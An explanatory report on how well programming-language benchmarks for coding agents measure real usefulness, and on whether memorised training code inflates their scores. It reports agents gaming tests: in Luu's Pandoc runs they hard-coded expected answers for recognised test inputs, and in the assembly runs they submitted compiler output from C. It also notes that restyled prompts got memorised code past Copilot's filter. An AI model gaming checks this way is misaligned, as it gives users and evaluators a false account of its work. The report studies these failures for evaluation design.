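# How well programming-language benchmarks for coding agents measure real-world usefulness

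## What do these benchmarks measure, and why might memorised code distort them?

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code by itself, using tools such as a command shell and a file editor. Agents can work in almost any programming language, so a team that once chose a language to suit its programmers may now want one that suits the agent. To compare languages, several people have had an agent write the same program in a number of them, then measured how often the result worked, how long it took and how much it cost.

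The program is often a copy of well-known software, such as the version-control system Git. This is convenient because the correct behaviour is whatever the original does. But the model's training data very probably included the original's source code and other people's rewrites of it. A high score may therefore depend heavily on memorised code, in which case a team using the score to plan new software would expect too much from the model.

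### One run, from prompt to score

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Model providers generally charge by the token, so token counts are also a measure of cost.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model produces either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a closing message. The prompt grows with every round, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. A session with thirty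 rounds of compiler errors therefore costs far more to run than one in which the first attempt compiles, even if the finished programs are equally long.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score applies to the combination.

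A small experiment from March 2026 shows what a run looks like. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a much simplified Git in 13 languages, working in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The agent started with only a specification and a test script, and the prompt was one line: "Read SPEC-v1.txt, implement it, and make sure test-v1.sh passes." In Python, the agent took, on average, about six round trips and 33 seconds to write 113 lines that could create a repository, add files, commit them and list the history. A second prompt of the same form asked for four more commands. After roughly seven more round trips and 42 seconds, the program had grown to 235 lines, and the whole job had cost $0.38.

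The benchmark then scores the finished program with tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the result. A test for a Git copy, for example, might make a commit and check that the history lists it. Usually a program succeeds only if it passes every test. The share of tasks on which the agent's program succeeds is called the resolve rate, or pass@1 when one attempt per task counts. Model output varies between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Endoh repeated each condition 20 times, and the Rust runs averaged 114 seconds with a standard deviation of 55. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

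Whether the agent can see the tests matters a great deal. Endoh's agent could see them. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) also showed the agent every test, and added to the prompt, "These are the only tests I care about." The paper defends this as realistic, since programmers do not hide tests from their agents and simply tell them to continue until everything passes. This seems a fair description of how people work, but it leaves open whether the program works on anything else. An agent can write code that handles only the tested inputs, or leave out parts of the specification that the tests do not cover. The paper reports cheating in only 2 of 2,000 sessions, but a search for cheating might well miss such omissions. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, guard against both kinds of failure.

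### Three designs under one name

People use the phrase "programming-language benchmark" for experiments that answer quite different questions.

A language comparison holds the task fixed and varies the language. Endoh's experiment does this, as does the study by Wu and colleagues, who gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. They fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline token use and estimates a multiplier for each language relative to Python. Differences between problems accounted for 73% to 97% of the variance in token use, depending on which of the five models was tested. If each language had been tested on different problems, that variation could easily have hidden any effect of the language. After adjusting for it, OCaml used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python, while accuracy mostly changed little.

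Pooled benchmarks use different tasks for each language. SWE-bench Multilingual contains 300 tasks from 42 public code repositories in 9 languages, and *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) contains 2,132 in 8 languages. Each task is a real bug report or feature request. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent's change must make certain failing tests pass ("fail-to-pass") without breaking tests that passed before ("pass-to-pass"). These benchmarks can show whether an agent can work in languages other than Python, but they are a poor basis for ranking languages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, resolved 58% of the Rust tasks and 29% of those in C and C++. But its results also varied within Rust, where it resolved all 5 tasks from the command shell nushell and only 2 of 7 from the code checker ruff. The benchmark's creator acknowledges that the tasks may just be harder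 in some languages.

In the remaining design, the difficulty comes from the language itself. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets 80 short problems in five esoteric languages. GitHub holds between 340 and more than 60,000 times as much Python, depending on the language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) turns four of these languages into a test for agents. An agent can run its program locally without limit, but it gets only three submissions per problem. Each submission is run against six hidden tests, and the agent learns only how many passed. Although nobody would ship software in these languages, they stand in for a company's internal languages and configuration formats, which no public code covers. They are also an extreme case of low-resource languages, which have little public code to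 learn from. OCaml and Rust are milder cases. Wu and colleagues note that one large public collection of training code holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and less of OCaml.

What follows is mainly about language comparisons, because they are the only design that bears directly on the choice of language. The other two designs are used to check their results.

### Usefulness, defined so that someone can check it

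"Real-world usefulness" needs a testable definition. A reasonable one is that the software works on inputs nobody tested during development, a maintainer of the project would accept it, and someone can change it later, all at a tolerable cost.

Held-out tests check the condition about unseen inputs, provided they cover enough of the specification. Checking whether a change would be accepted requires a human reviewer, or at least the criteria a reviewer would apply. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists five grounds for rejecting an agent's change: wrong or missing core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting faults, and other quality problems such as brittle or unreadable code. A change is ready to merge only if it has none of these. Passing tests is a much weaker standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not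 be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes it examined that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bug fixes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the figure as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The gap between passing tests and being accepted is still large, and memorised code need not be the cause.

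An experimenter can test whether software can be changed later by having an agent or a person add a feature, then recording what it costs and what breaks. Endoh's second phase does this on a small scale, though a program of about 200 lines is too short to test its design much. Wu and colleagues count the tokens used in failed sessions as well as successful ones, because the user pays for both. A full account would also include the time people spend reviewing and repairing the result.

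Programming-language comparisons generally measure the cost of running the agent well. They measure correctness on unseen inputs only when they hide tests from the agent, and they provide very little evidence about whether developers would accept the code or how easily they could change it later.

### The objection about memorised code

In August 2026 a programmer raised a doubt about one comparison, in which agents wrote a decoder for the compression format zstd and a version of the document converter Pandoc in many languages. The doubt applies to the whole family of such experiments, and it is really a chain of four claims:

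1. Models retrieve code from their training corpus, the text and code on which their developers trained them.
2. They restyle it, meaning that they rewrite remembered code in another style or programming language. Many researchers call this style transfer.
3. Retrieval and restyling together would explain why results come out so similar across languages.
4. People's experience in real work would therefore tell more than these experiments do.

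Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in the training corpus, is not enough to show that an agent is retrieving memorised code. Git's source code is public, so it is almost certainly in the corpus, but a model does not retain everything it was trained on. Better evidence would be output that repeats the original nearly word for word (verbatim memorisation), or that keeps the logic of particular training code in different wording or structure (functional memorisation). Functional memorisation is harder to establish because two competent programmers may arrive at the same logic independently. Shared arbitrary details, such as a needless check or an old bug that no specification calls for, are stronger evidence because they are unlikely to appear twice by chance. The case for retrieval would weaken if agents did just as well on equally hard programs written after the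 training data ended.

The claim that agents restyle memorised code into another language needs evidence that recall survives the change of language. If a program were publicly available only in C, and an agent's OCaml version had the same odd division into functions and the same undocumented quirks, that would be strong evidence. Similar success on a program with public versions in a dozen languages would be much weaker evidence, because the model could be recalling each version directly. Finding that an agent's versions in different languages share no more structure than the specification requires would weaken the claim.

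The third claim has serious competing explanations. Scores would also converge if models had a general programming skill that hardly depends on the language, or if the task were so easy that models scored near the maximum in every language. Nearly all of Endoh's 600 runs passed the test script, which left little room for languages to differ in correctness. Memorised code could even make scores diverge, if a model remembered a Python version of a program but no Haskell one.

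A comparison of gaps could separate these explanations. Let G be the difference in score between a widely used language and a low-resource one. An experimenter would measure G once on famous programs and once on unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty, with both sets hard enough to stay off the ceiling. If remembered code was holding the languages together, then

G(unfamiliar) − G(famous) > 0,

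because the low-resource language has lost its support. If general skill explains the convergence, the difference should be near zero, even if every score is lower on the unfamiliar programs. Matching the difficulty would be the hard part. A positive result would also need care, since an unfamiliar program might call for libraries that only the popular language has.

The fourth claim does not follow from the other three. Even inflated benchmarks could be better evidence than deployment reports, meaning accounts or measurements of agents doing work that someone needed done. In real use, people choose their own tasks and languages, seldom run the same job twice, and tend to write about striking successes and failures. A deployment report would be more trustworthy than a benchmark if it counted all the attempts and followed the software for some time afterwards. The claim would be stronger if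 deployment reports predicted the outcomes of later projects better than benchmark scores did, and weaker if the reports mostly contradicted one another.

### Skill, knowledge and memory

Models can retain different kinds of knowledge from training, but the objection treats them as one. Writing a zstd decoder, for example, requires an agent to read a specification, keep track of bits and bytes, and find its own mistakes. These are general programming skills that carry over to other programs. The agent may also already know the published format, including how its compression codes work, much as an engineer who had worked on compression would. Or the model may remember one implementation, down to its functions and the order of its steps.

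Small changes to the task can help distinguish between skill, knowledge of the original, and a remembered implementation. If an experimenter alters the format and documents the change, a skilled agent should still succeed, knowledge of the original should still help with the unaltered parts, and a remembered implementation will be wrong wherever the change applies. Endoh's specification happens to include such a change. It replaces Git's hash function with a custom one so that agents don't need a library, which means code recalled directly from Git would fail without adjustment.

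A benchmark score is inflated for a given use to the extent that it depends on something the model would lack in that use. A company that wants a well-known C library rewritten in Rust loses nothing if the model remembers the original, and may benefit. For a team that needs a new decoder for a published format, the model's knowledge of the format helps, but its memory of an existing decoder helps only as far as the new one can resemble it. A team with a private billing system and its own configuration language can rely only on the model's skill and whatever general knowledge applies. Sharma and colleagues argue that success in this last kind of setting depends less on recalling familiar patterns than on working out the rules during the session.

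For choosing a language, the ranking matters more than the scores themselves. If memorisation raised every language's score by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right. The ranking goes wrong when memorisation helps some languages more than others, or when it raises every score so close to the maximum that real differences disappear.

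## Which programming language do agents handle best, according to the comparisons?

No comparison through October 2026 has found a clear winner among widely used languages. On short programs, agents usually spend least in Python, Ruby or JavaScript. On larger programs that advantage shrinks or disappears, and the ranking changes with the task, the model and the effort setting. Agents do worse in assembly, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions, and usually in languages with little public code.

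Much of the debate is about types. In a statically typed language, such as Rust, Java or C, the compiler checks before the program runs that each piece of data is of the expected kind. Dynamically typed languages, such as Python and Ruby, leave that check until the code runs. People who favour static typing for agents expect the compiler to catch mistakes early. Those who favour dynamic typing usually argue that the agent has less to write, so the user pays for fewer tokens.

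### Short code is not always cheap code

The argument about tokens draws heavily on a blog post by Martin Alderson, who counted them in solutions from Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same small tasks in nearly a thousand languages. Alderson had Claude Code pick tasks with solutions in all 19 of the languages under study, then run the solutions through a copy of GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Solutions in Clojure, a dialect of Lisp, averaged 109 tokens, and those in C needed 2.6 times as many. Haskell and F# are statically typed, but they came close to the tersest dynamic languages because their compilers infer most types, so programmers don't have to write them out. Alderson later added APL and J, two similar languages known for brevity. APL needed 110 tokens because the tokenizer breaks each of its special symbols into several tokens, while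 J, which uses ordinary keyboard characters, needed 70.

Alderson counted the tokens in finished programs, without testing any agents, and warned that the exercise was not a scientific study. The conclusion spread without that warning. When the programmer Dan Luu searched for how many tokens dynamic and static languages use, Google's AI summary stated as a general fact that dynamic languages use fewer, and cited Alderson's post.

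The count leaves out everything an agent writes on the way to the finished program, which is nearly all of its output. Wu and colleagues compared the length of the final file with the model's total output for three of their five models. The median OCaml file was 272 tokens long, about the same as Java's 276 and shorter than Rust's 303. But the median OCaml session used 6,706 tokens, compared with 2,972 for Java and 2,548 for Python. In a typical session, the finished file made up between 4.5% and 8.4% of the output, depending on the language, so halving the length of the code would have saved a few percent at most. The pattern was similar in Endoh's small Git, where the OCaml and Haskell versions were about as short as the Ruby one, at 216, 224 and 219 lines, but cost $0.58 and $0.74, compared with $0.36 for Ruby.

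Part of Alderson's argument may still hold. It was mainly about the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and an agent working in a large existing codebase reads far more code than it writes. Wu and colleagues based their main comparison on what the models wrote, using problems with no existing code to read. Concise languages might help agents in a large repository, though nobody seems to have measured this.

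### Where the extra tokens go

Wu and colleagues used contest problems, the smallest tasks in any careful comparison of agents across languages. The table gives their estimates of the output tokens agents used in each language, relative to Python on the same problem. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from Python's.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
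| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.85* | 1.07* | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |

OCaml's cost stands out for Gemma and Qwen, which are small enough to run on a single server. For GPT-5.5, OCaml costs the same as Java and slightly less than Rust, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The extra cost for GPT-5.5 seems to come more from using any language other than Python, which adds about 30%, than from using an unfamiliar one.

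Comparisons of token use between languages also depend on how the tokens are totalled. The statistical model uses the logarithm of token counts, so its multipliers describe a typical problem, but a few hard problems account for much of the total. Wu and colleagues also divided all the tokens, including those from failed sessions, by the number of problems that the agent solved at some point. On that measure, Sonnet 4.6 used 6,099 tokens per solved problem in Python, 5,648 in OCaml, 4,795 in Java and 4,534 in Rust. Python had the highest figure even though it was the language in which Sonnet 4.6 used the fewest tokens on a typical problem. The agent had only one session per problem in each language, so a few long sessions could have caused this reversal, but a team would have to pay for those sessions too.

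To find out how the agents used their tokens, the researchers tested every intermediate version the agents saved. When Gemma wrote OCaml, 92% of the failing versions did not compile. It often alternated between two or three broken attempts, repeating them byte for byte. On one problem, it failed to make progress 14 times before it identified the type error. After it fixed the error, the same algorithm passed every test. GPT-5.5 had much less trouble. Its first saved version was correct on 90 of the 100 Python problems, though 27 of its OCaml sessions began with a failing version.

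The agents also avoided the unfamiliar language by working in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python during 27% of its OCaml problems, 19% of its Rust problems and 18% of its Java problems. Sonnet once spent 23 turns testing ideas in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. Some of the cost of OCaml therefore comes from working in Python and translating the result, and the final OCaml score is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem in OCaml alone.

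Other waste had little to do with the language. Gemma typically produced thousands more tokens after it had a correct program. It polished the code, reasoned about whether it was fast enough, and sometimes never ran the tests.

Luu objects that problems that take GPT-5.5 about a thousand tokens are too small to matter to a working programmer, that better models were available, and that visible tests lead to brittle code. The objection about size is strong, and Wu and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to whole repositories. The objection about tests seems weaker here than it would be for a large program, because a contest problem requires only one short computation and a median of 22 tests covers a fair amount of it.

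### A small Git and a missing file

Endoh's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 used larger programs, of a few hundred lines. It tested 15 conditions: the 13 languages, plus Python and Ruby with added type checkers. Each condition had 20 trials in each of two phases, for 600 runs in total. Cost and time below are averages for the two phases together.

| Language | Cost | Time | Runs that passed | Lines of code |
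|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73 s | 40 of 40 | 219 |
| Python | $0.38 | 75 s | 40 of 40 | 235 |
| Go | $0.50 | 102 s | 40 of 40 | 324 |
| Rust | $0.54 | 114 s | 38 of 40 | 303 |
| C | $0.74 | 156 s | 40 of 40 | 517 |
| Haskell | $0.74 | 174 s | 39 of 40 | 224 |

Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the cheapest and varied least from run to run. Endoh helps develop Ruby and asked readers to keep that bias in mind. Comparing runs with and without a type checker gives the most direct evidence about types, since the rest of the language stays the same. Strict checking made the Python runs 1.6 to 1.7 times slower and the Ruby runs 2.0 to 3.2 times slower. In a 200-line program, though, a type checker has little chance to save as much time as it takes.

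Much of the gap came from starting a project. In the first phase, which began with an empty folder, OCaml took 81 seconds and Python 33. When the agent extended its own program in the second phase, OCaml took 47 seconds and Python 42. Perl and Lua also caught up, but C and Haskell did not. Endoh suggests that some languages are slower at the start because they need configuration files, but Perl and Lua can run from a single file, as Python does, so this can't be the whole explanation.

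The custom hash function in the specification may also have biased the comparison, because hash functions usually rely on fixed-size integers, which some languages handle more naturally than others. Endoh later tried Elixir twice, and the runs took 167 and 392 seconds. A reader blamed Elixir's weakness with these integers.

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh said this might be coincidence but noted that both languages have unusual concepts, such as Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data. In one of the Rust logs, the agent claimed that the tests were wrong. Endoh attributed this to hallucination because the other Rust trials had succeeded. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* repeated Endoh's account of the failures and the hallucination to a wider readership.

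Luu went through the test setup and found a different cause:

1. Each agent built a program called `minigit` in its own folder. The tests were supposed to call it as `../minigit`, which means "one folder up from here".
2. One test called `../../minigit` instead, two folders up. There was no file there, so the test failed however good the agent's program was.
3. The two Rust runs reached that test while the file was still missing, and failed it.
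4. The first Go agent got round the problem by creating a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, at the missing location. The link pointed to its own Go program.
5. The link stayed in place. In every later run, whatever the language, that test ran the Go program.

Luu rescored the Rust programs by running them directly, and they all passed. Rust's two failures had come from the order of the runs, so they are not evidence of how well agents handle Rust, and the agent that complained about the tests was probably right. Endoh's figures fit this explanation because they show one Rust failure in each phase, which is what a single early trial would produce. The passes that later languages earned on that test are equally uninformative. Haskell's one failure remains unexplained, but one failure in 40 runs is too few to support a conclusion.

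Two other tests passed programs whether or not the value they were supposed to check was correct. Luu also found that many programs left out large parts of the specification and still passed. This affects the cost figures as well as the pass counts. The cost figures cover only the work needed to pass an incomplete test script, and if agents left out more in some languages than in others, the figures compare different amounts of work.

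### A decoder and a document converter

In the summer of 2026, Luu ran two larger comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, each at the "medium" and "ultra" effort settings. Before looking at the results, Luu wrote down some guesses, including 95% confidence that the general claim for dynamic languages would fail and 98% confidence that the claim of an advantage for J would fail.

In the first comparison, agents had to write a complete zstd decoder from the format's published specification and its corrections. They had no internet access and never saw the tests. There were 34 tests and 40 programs for each language at each effort setting. A decoder cost about $20.

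At medium effort, the results resembled Alderson's: excluding the obscure languages, dynamic languages were cheaper and more often correct than static ones. This pattern did not hold at ultra effort, where a couple of static languages did best and the better results included more static than dynamic languages. Testing only at medium effort would therefore have shown an advantage for dynamic languages that disappears with more effort. However, many programs written at ultra effort scored close to the maximum, so the order of the top languages means little.

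Assembly did poorly, and the obscure languages, which included J and Factor, generally did too. J had been the most economical language in Alderson's count. Across all the languages, popularity had a weak to moderate correlation with correct and cheap programs. Popular languages may do better because more public code is written in them, but Luu also suspects that AI companies create few artificial training exercises for obscure languages.

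A single repeated mistake can determine a language's ranking, as happened with Clojure. A byte in a compressed file can have any value from 0 to 255, but Clojure's ordinary conversion to a byte raises an error for anything above 127. The agents used it anyway, which caused 36 of the 40 Clojure programs at medium effort and 5 of the 40 at ultra to fail tests. This is a real weakness for work on raw bytes, but it is hardly evidence about Clojure for other work. Clojure did much better in Luu's second comparison, which involved converting documents.

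That second task was a version of Pandoc from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. Luu gave the agents ProgramBench's tests and scored the results on other tests the agents never saw. The job was far larger than the decoder, and most of the ultra runs lasted more than 12 hours. Luu again found no strong relationship between whether a language was statically or dynamically typed and its score or cost. Obscure languages tended to do poorly, and assembly fell much further behind than it had on zstd.

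The agents' results depended substantially on what Luu told them about the scoring. At first, several passed every visible test with code too brittle to use. Some recognised a test's input and printed the expected answer. Others copied the structure of the tests but filled it in with code that could handle variations, which made it hard to say where cheating began. Telling the agents not to cheat did not stop it. When Luu told them that hidden tests would determine the score, they did worse on the visible tests and substantially better on the hidden ones. The smaller comparisons could have the same problem, since Endoh's prompt and that of Wu and colleagues both made passing the visible tests the goal.

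The hidden tests missed one real difference between languages, so the pass rates make C and C++ look better than they should. Both languages allow a program to read or write outside its own memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker in. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found faults of this kind in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. In one of them, an incomplete LaTeX table made the program read past the end of its data. A similar check of the zstd decoders found no faults, but the agent that ran it tried only 4,000 inputs on each. Luu expects that finding and fixing the Pandoc faults would raise the cost of C and C++ well above that of Rust, whose compiler prevents most such errors.

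Luu's comparisons had plenty of setup faults of their own. Coding agents had built the setup, and Luu found at least one problem for every minute spent looking. Counting each affected language separately, Luu had more than 100 of them fixed and expects that others remain. Several would have produced a false ranking:

- The instructions for Haskell ruled out its usual library for handling raw bytes.
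- Zig had a very old compiler, and Rust lacked its standard formatting and code-checking tools.
- In assembly, agents wrote the program in C and submitted the compiler's output, which scored about as well as other languages until Luu changed the setup.

Luu has not published the code, so others cannot yet look for the remaining faults. The experiments are still useful for testing sweeping claims, because one good counterexample disproves a claim about all programming. They are a poor basis for ranking individual languages, and Luu warns against using them that way.

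### How close the mainstream languages are

The newest large comparison is Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which covers 79 models and includes results up to 29 October. Agents translate 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, into the other four languages. They work offline and have access to the original source. Each translation is run against roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests, and a separate check confirms that the agent used the requested language. The table gives the percentage of hidden tests passed in each target language. The second row averages the ten models with the best overall results on these programs.

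| | Python | Java | Kotlin | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 79 models | 22.9 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 22.2 |
| Ten strongest models | 62.0 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 59.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.5 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 68.5 |

Averaged over all 79 models, the scores for each language lie within 1.3 percentage points of one another. This understates the differences between languages, because many of the weaker models fail nearly everything in every language. Among the ten strongest models, the range is about five points, which is still small compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Luu's experiments, averages 47% on these programs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages 70%.

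Individual models' scores can vary more between languages than the average does. Gemini 4 Argon scores 21 points higher in Java than in Rust, while GPT-6 Astra does slightly better in Rust than in Java and worst in Python. Each language has only about 24 programs, so a few complete failures could account for much of a gap like Gemini's. A team that has already chosen a model would do better to check that model's row than the average, and then try a few tasks of its own.

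The main limitation of these results is that the agents translate a program they can read, which is easier than designing one. The gap in scores between languages might be wider if the tasks supplied only a specification. No two languages have exactly the same set of tasks, because a program already written in Java, for example, cannot be a Java task. Vals AI reports costs only by model, so the table doesn't show which language is cheapest. It has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests and a different harness, and the scores may change.

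Benchmarks with different tasks for each language produce very different rankings. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on development work in large software systems, the best agent resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best rates in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent resolved any TypeScript tasks. Java is at the top of the Vals AI averages but among the weaker languages in *LoLBench*, most likely because its tasks there are harder.

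There is less evidence on less widely used languages, but most of it supports the same conclusion. Gemma found a correct solution at some point for 62% of the contest problems in OCaml and for at least 82% in each of the other languages. GPT-5.5 did so for 97% or more in all four, so stronger models had closed that gap, at least on problems this easy. Small differences in familiarity can matter too. In HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages*, five models from 2025 scored between 9.7 and 18.7 points higher in MySQL than in Oracle SQL, another dialect of the same database language. HackerNoon links such gaps to popularity but warns that the models may have seen many of the problems in training.

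Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark is a more demanding test. It has agents build the same large programs in a popular language and an obscure one, generally Go and Ada, but its leaderboard gives only each model's average over both.

Agents therefore reach similar correctness in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++ when they translate programs, and strong models do so in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml when they solve contest problems. In Luu's larger tasks, neither static nor dynamic languages did better as a group. Costs and memory safety still differ more between languages than correctness does, and correctness still lags in assembly and many of the obscure languages.

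### Which claims the results rule out

Dynamic languages cost agents less for Endoh's small programs and for the zstd decoder at medium effort, but not for the decoder at ultra effort or for Pandoc. The claim that very dense languages save money has even less support, since J was among the languages that did poorly when an agent had to write a large program in it. The small Git gives no evidence that Rust's difficulty makes agents fail once the Rust programs run against the right file.

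Luu's tasks also count against two other common beliefs: that agents will write bad PHP because they learned from so much of it, and that a powerful language like Haskell is now the sensible choice because agents make rewriting easier. Neither prediction came true for zstd or Pandoc. Two tasks and one model are enough to reject these beliefs as general rules, though either might hold for other kinds of work.

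The advice to choose a popular language has weak support. It fits most of the results, but popular languages have more public code, better tools and probably more attention from AI companies, and none of these experiments separates the effects of the three. The advice also doesn't help in choosing between popular languages.

The comparisons don't settle whether static typing becomes more useful as software grows. One of Luu's readers predicted that static languages would overtake dynamic ones on the larger task, but they did not. However, the two tasks, zstd and Pandoc, differ in much more than size, and both ended when the program was finished. Static typing should help most when someone returns to a large program months later to change it. The closest test of that is the second phase of Endoh's experiment, in which the agent extended a program of about 100 to 300 lines that it had just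 written. The comparisons also don't show which language agents handle best when the specification is unclear. Luu tried to test this with the rules of a complicated board game, but the agents scored about zero in every language.

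## Can a model rewrite memorised code in another form or language?

Models can reproduce the logic of specific training code in different wording, at least for short functions in a single programming language. In the most careful test so far, from June 2026, they did this for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions. The objection about memorised code also depends on models being able to recall code in a different programming language from the original. Nobody appears to have measured that, or how much of a whole program an agent reproduces from memory in different wording.

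### Why a text comparison misses restyled code

To test for verbatim memorisation, an experimenter gives the model the beginning of a file from its training corpus and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the file. A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, found that code models memorise training data and that larger models memorise more of it. According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), models are more likely to memorise frequent snippets, and they memorise licence texts most often. Experimenters therefore need to check which text matched, because a copied licence notice is little evidence that the model memorised the program below it.

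An exact comparison misses a copy if even one character has changed, so researchers usually score similarity instead. BLEU, a score from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when two texts share more sequences of one to four tokens. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, turns each program into a stream of syntax symbols, leaving out layout, comments and names, and reports how much of the two streams matches.

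Whether these scores catch a copy depends on how much has changed. Researchers who study copied code distinguish four types of clone:

- Type 1 clones differ only in spacing and comments.
- Type 2 clones also use different names for variables and functions.
- Type 3 clones also have some different, extra or missing statements.
- Type 4 clones do the same job with a different structure.

Plain text comparison starts to fail with Type 2 clones. JPlag can handle renaming and some editing, but it isn't designed to detect Type 4 clones. A working translation into another programming language is effectively a Type 4 clone, because it keeps hardly any of the original syntax.

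*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of this problem. At the time, GitHub's Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Small changes to the style of the prompt, such as a different naming convention, made Copilot produce memorised code in the new style, which the option did not block. The researchers also built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but the models produced close paraphrases instead. When they counted near matches as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text. These results are now dated, and they show only light restyling, with new names or punctuation around the same structure.

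### One function in three forms

An invented example shows how quickly textual similarity disappears. Suppose a courier's public code contains this function, with prices in pence:

```python
def delivery_fee(weight, zone):
    fee = 410
    if zone == "island":
        fee = 975
    if weight > 12:
        fee = fee + 330
    return fee
```

Here are the same rules with new names and a different structure:

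```python
def shipping_cost(kg, area):
    extra = 330 if kg > 12 else 0
    return {"island": 975}.get(area, 410) + extra
```

And here they are in OCaml:

```ocaml
let shipping_cost kg area =
  let extra = if kg > 12 then 330 else 0 in
  match area with
  | "island" -> 975 + extra
  | _ -> 410 + extra
```

All three versions give a price of 1,305 pence for sending 20 kilograms to an island, and their prices are the same for every other order in whole kilograms. The table shows how many of each version's runs of three neighbouring symbols, such as `if zone ==`, also occur in the original. It also includes a version that changes only the names. In the last column, every function or variable name counts as the same symbol.

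| Version | Shared runs, names compared | Shared runs, names ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Original with new names | 5 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Restructured Python | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| OCaml | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

A comparison that ignores names matches all of the renamed copy, less than half of the restructured copy, and almost none of the OCaml version. Most of the 12 matching runs in the restructured copy come from the line that introduces the function and its inputs.

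Equal behaviour would not prove that a model had remembered the courier's code. If the prompt listed the prices, any competent programmer could have written all three versions. If it gave only the function's name and inputs, the model could hardly have guessed 410, 975, 330 and the 12-kilogram limit, so it must have learned them somewhere. But the same price list might appear in many files, and the output would not show which one the model had learned from.

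Language comparisons resemble the case where the prompt lists the prices, because the agents usually work from a specification. Any correct program must behave as the specification requires, so we can't tell from its correctness where the code came from.

### Running the code to find remembered logic

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for remembered logic by running the code. They were mainly concerned about leaks: a company whose private pricing or fraud rules ended up in a training corpus would want to know whether a model could reproduce them. Under their definition, a model has functionally memorised a function if three conditions hold:

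1. The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
2. Its text is not close to the original, meaning that the BLEU score is below 0.75.
3. A reference model with less exposure to the function, given the same prompt, does not produce a version that behaves like the original.

They measure behaviour with a simple proportion:

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σₖ [Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

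Here x is the original function, y is the model's version, and I₁ to I_N are the test inputs, usually ten. Exec records everything observable when a function runs, including its return value, errors, printed text and file changes. The bracket is 1 if the two records are identical and 0 otherwise. If the two functions agree on eight of ten inputs, S is 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

Real functions rarely run on their own, because they depend on libraries, databases and other parts of their project. The researchers had Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, build a working environment for each function, choose inputs that exercised its different branches, and run the original alongside both models' versions. This gave a usable result for about 90% of functions in most languages and about 80% in Rust. When Opus 4.7 wrote the inputs and supporting code without working as an agent, only 13% of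 the Python functions it tried gave a usable result.

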